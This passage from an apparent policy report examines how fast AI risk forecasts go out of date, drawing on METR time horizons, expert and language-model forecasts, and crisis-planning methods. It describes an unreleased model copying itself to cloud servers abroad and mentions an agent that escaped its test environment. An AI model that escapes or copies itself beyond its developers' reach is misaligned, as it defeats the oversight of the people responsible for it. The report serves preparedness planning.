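A panel like that would judge the AI agents available the week it met, but the government would rely on its answer for two years, during which developers would release many new models. An assessment can go out of date quickly even if its organisers chose the right people and asked a good question.

### How quickly the evidence ages

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR tracks progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures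 how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works.

In March 2024, the time horizon of leading models was about 4 minutes. In February 2026, it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling roughly every three months. This starting date exaggerates the speed, because GPT-4 had already reached about 4 minutes a year earlier. Counting from then, the horizon doubled every four to five months, still faster than the seven months in the article's title.

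The 12-hour figure is uncertain. METR first estimated 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure after finding a mistake in its calculations. METR (2026) also found that leaving out publicly available tasks would cut the model's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours, which is still about 100 times the 2024 figure.

METR struggles to keep its tasks hard enough. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. On 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

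Another team measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that the time horizon for such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the team estimates that the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September 2026, is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

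### What one surprise shows about a forecast

In 2025, LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 60% for 2040, with a quarter of experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%.

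AI solved two of these problems in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) links to a version of the proof that a computer can check. OpenAI had set its model to work on all six remaining problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," one of its researchers said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

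The second was the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude's help (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later (Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

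Events forecast at 20% should happen about one time in five, so a single occurrence does not make the forecast wrong. The proofs do count in favour of people who gave higher figures. Someone who equally trusted a forecaster who said 20% and one who said 60% should now favour the second by three to one, because the second gave the event three times the probability.

The timing is more surprising than the event, because a 20% chance spread evenly over five years is about 4% a year, and the first proof came about a year after the survey. This is fairly strong evidence that the experts underestimated the speed of progress. The second proof adds less evidence than it seems to, because both came from the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics. However, forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Repeated errors in the same direction are a better reason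 than any single theorem to raise a panel's forecasts of AI capabilities, but they are much weaker evidence about its forecasts of harm.

The exact wording of the question also matters. The prizes for these problems remained unclaimed as of 3 December, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), so if LEAP had asked whether AI would win one, the question would still be open.

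### Asking the same question again

The simplest way to keep a forecast current is to ask for it again. LEAP did this in Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, when it repeated a question from its first survey nine months earlier. The question was how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. Panellists divided their probability among the levels, so an expected level can be calculated for each person.

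| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute compared only people who had answered both times, so a change in who replied cannot explain the shift. The comparison included 264 experts and superforecasters, about two-thirds of those on the panel. Superforecasters changed their answers the most, which halved the gap between their answers and the experts'.

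Individual answers changed more than the averages did. Fifteen percent of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much. Some had presumably changed their minds about AI, while others may have read a vague scale differently the second time. Organisers could estimate how much the differences in reading matter by repeating the question after a week or two, before much had happened.

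Even a monthly survey can fall behind. In the same wave, panellists forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

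The median expert also expected AI to reach 8 hours at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or about ten months at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. But a model that reached 8 hours at 80% reliability would almost certainly have a 50% horizon far above 16 hours, so METR would need harder tasks to confirm the result.

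Repeating questions costs little money, but it uses busy panellists' attention. Each repeated question also takes the place of a new one, unless the survey gets longer, and then more people drop out.

### Weekly forecasts by language models

Language models can answer the same questions repeatedly without fatigue. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of language models' forecasts. Each week, every model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of key sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

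The group consists of the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. AIRO reports the median of their forecasts. The table compares AIRO's first figures with those of LEAP's experts, who answered a similar question in May and June. Both sets of figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A catastrophe again means the death of at least 10% of humanity.

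| AI-caused catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The first two AIRO figures imply a steep rise in risk. After the first year, the remaining 0.46 percentage points are spread over a little over three years, or about 0.14% a year, which is 14 times the first year's risk. In one of their conditional forecasts, the models put the risk by 2030 at 1.42 times as high, or roughly 0.67%, if AI advanced faster than predicted over the next six months.

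The best evidence for trusting such forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. But Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, precisely worded questions may not carry over to distant and vague ones, a limit that applies to AI models and superforecasters alike. AIRO's four models are all highly capable, yet their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

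The dashboard can also change simply because one model replaces another. The median of four answers is the average of the middle two, so the two models between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra must have averaged 6% for 2050. If a new model that answered 7.5%, like GPT-6 Astra, replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to at least 6.75%. Readers might mistake this for a response to news. Running the old and new groups side by side for a few weeks would show how much of a change came from the switch.

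AIRO's models may also find LEAP's results in their searches, and if they do, any agreement with the experts is not independent confirmation. Like the simulated Delphi panels, AIRO is easy to rerun, so it is useful for detecting changes, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

### Triggers for a new assessment

Assessors can decide in advance which developments would prompt a reassessment, instead of updating on a fixed schedule. In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues give two examples: an AI system independently completing a software project that lasts several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should make planners who assume slow progress reconsider.

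The right signal to act on depends on the decision. Security officials should act before a model is released, based on what it can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Employment officials can wait for evidence such as job losses or falling wages, but they still need to prepare early because setting up a retraining programme or expanding unemployment insurance can take years.

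Different organisations would have to watch these signals. METR and other outside testers can measure the length of tasks AI can complete. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute can test for dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity. Only developers can see directly how much of their research is done by AI, and a company may not want to share this if its competitors don't. Sarma and colleagues suggest that developers agree on standard measures, voluntarily or with government help.

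Both of RAND's examples would be difficult to use as written. Two working weeks are 80 hours, five times the task length at which METR's measurements become unreliable. The share of research that AI has automated depends on whether assessors count tasks, hours or the value of the results. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, and as of May 2026 it had not published time horizons for some recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

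Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires", thresholds that would automatically trigger a policy response. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. People disagree about what a threshold means once a model reaches it, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

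That is a good argument against fixing the response in advance, but a weaker one against requiring a review of the assessment. A rule could require a new estimate within 30 days and leave the response open. Under such a rule, the organisers of the epidemic study would have recalled their experts in April 2025, when AI matched the top virologists. A false alarm would take up some of the experts' time, while a missed change could leave officials relying on a figure that is five times too low.

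### Planning the response

Governments can also prepare in ways that depend less on the forecast. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without estimating how likely each crisis is. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect varied scenarios in four areas: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. In each area, the researchers choose three features with two possible values, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations.
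2. List what a government might need to do. Each entry combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. The researchers listed 65.
3. Judge every entry against every scenario. Three questions have yes-or-no answers: is it needed, could a competent government do it without preparation, and would the response fail without it? Effectiveness and side effects each get a score from 1 to 3.
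4. Choose a rule for setting priorities, such as preferring whatever helps in the most scenarios without causing severe side effects.

One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself overnight from its developer's computers to rented cloud servers. The developer tells the government the next morning, and three days later there are copies in several countries. The raters look for the first moment when there is a need to act, a responsible government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. In this example, that moment is the morning the developer tells the government. The raters then ask whether an unprepared government could act before the situation got worse. If ordering a foreign cloud company to shut down servers required a new law, three days would not be enough.

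The following ratings are invented, but they use the researchers' scales.

| Action | Possible without preparation? | Essential? | Effectiveness | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order cloud companies to shut down the copies | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Put one department in charge | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| Coordinate shutdowns with other governments | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |

A government that wanted helpful actions without severe side effects would choose all three. If it counted only decisive actions, it would choose the shutdown order. If it refused to harm anyone else, it would reject that order, because ordinary customers might lose their servers too.

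The researchers have so far rated only 13 of the 65 actions, each at most twice, so their results mainly illustrate the method. They judged that some loss-of-control scenarios would require 12 of the 13 actions, with no substitute for any of them. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When only decisive actions counted, containing a deployed model ranked first, in 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions fell to 4%.

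These plans should stay useful for longer than forecasts, because a government needs the power to shut down servers whichever model escapes. But they take a lot of work to make. Rating 65 actions against 28 scenarios means considering 1,820 pairs, with up to five judgements for each. The method also doesn't show how much to spend or when, and because it gives every scenario equal weight, the choice of scenarios determines the priorities. Scenarios can also become outdated. The US government based a list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism, and the list continued to reflect them long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend revisiting the scenarios at agreed signposts, so their method still needs triggers for review.

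### Update intervals and the parts that age fastest

METR added new models to its results on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, about once a month, although it did not cover every release. Most assessments change much less often. The table's last column shows how much longer the tasks that AI can complete would become between updates, assuming their length doubles every seven months, the slower of the rates above.

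| Assessment | Time between updates | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| AIRO | 1 week | 2% |
| Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 | 6 months | 1.8 times |
| LEAP's repeated question | 9 months | 2.4 times |
| International AI Safety Report, main editions | About 1 year | 3.3 times |
| UK National Risk Register, latest two editions | 18 months | 6 times |
| UK AI scenarios, including their 2026 revision | About 2.5 years | 20 times |
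| Finland's Report on the Future | 4 years | Over 100 times |

A 20-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not mean a catastrophe is 20 times as likely. Publication delays add to the problem. The final round of the MIT Delphi study was in November 2025, but the results came out in June 2026, by which time task length would have doubled even at the slower rate.

Descriptions of what AI can do age fastest. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity. That September, a UK minister told Parliament about the agent that had escaped from its test environment. Benchmarks last somewhat longer, but the leading ones often stop distinguishing between models within two years. A probability estimate is outdated as soon as AI passes the capability level the forecasters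 assumed.

Other parts of an assessment can last for years. New models don't change how many people depend on medical equipment at home, and they have little effect on how long staff take to restart a power station by hand. Public views about acceptable losses usually take longer than a month to change. For the question about power, water and hospital care in Britain, the government could therefore update its description of AI agents every month and ask the panel for new probabilities whenever a trigger was met. The engineers would need to revise their account of manual controls only when the equipment or staffing changed.
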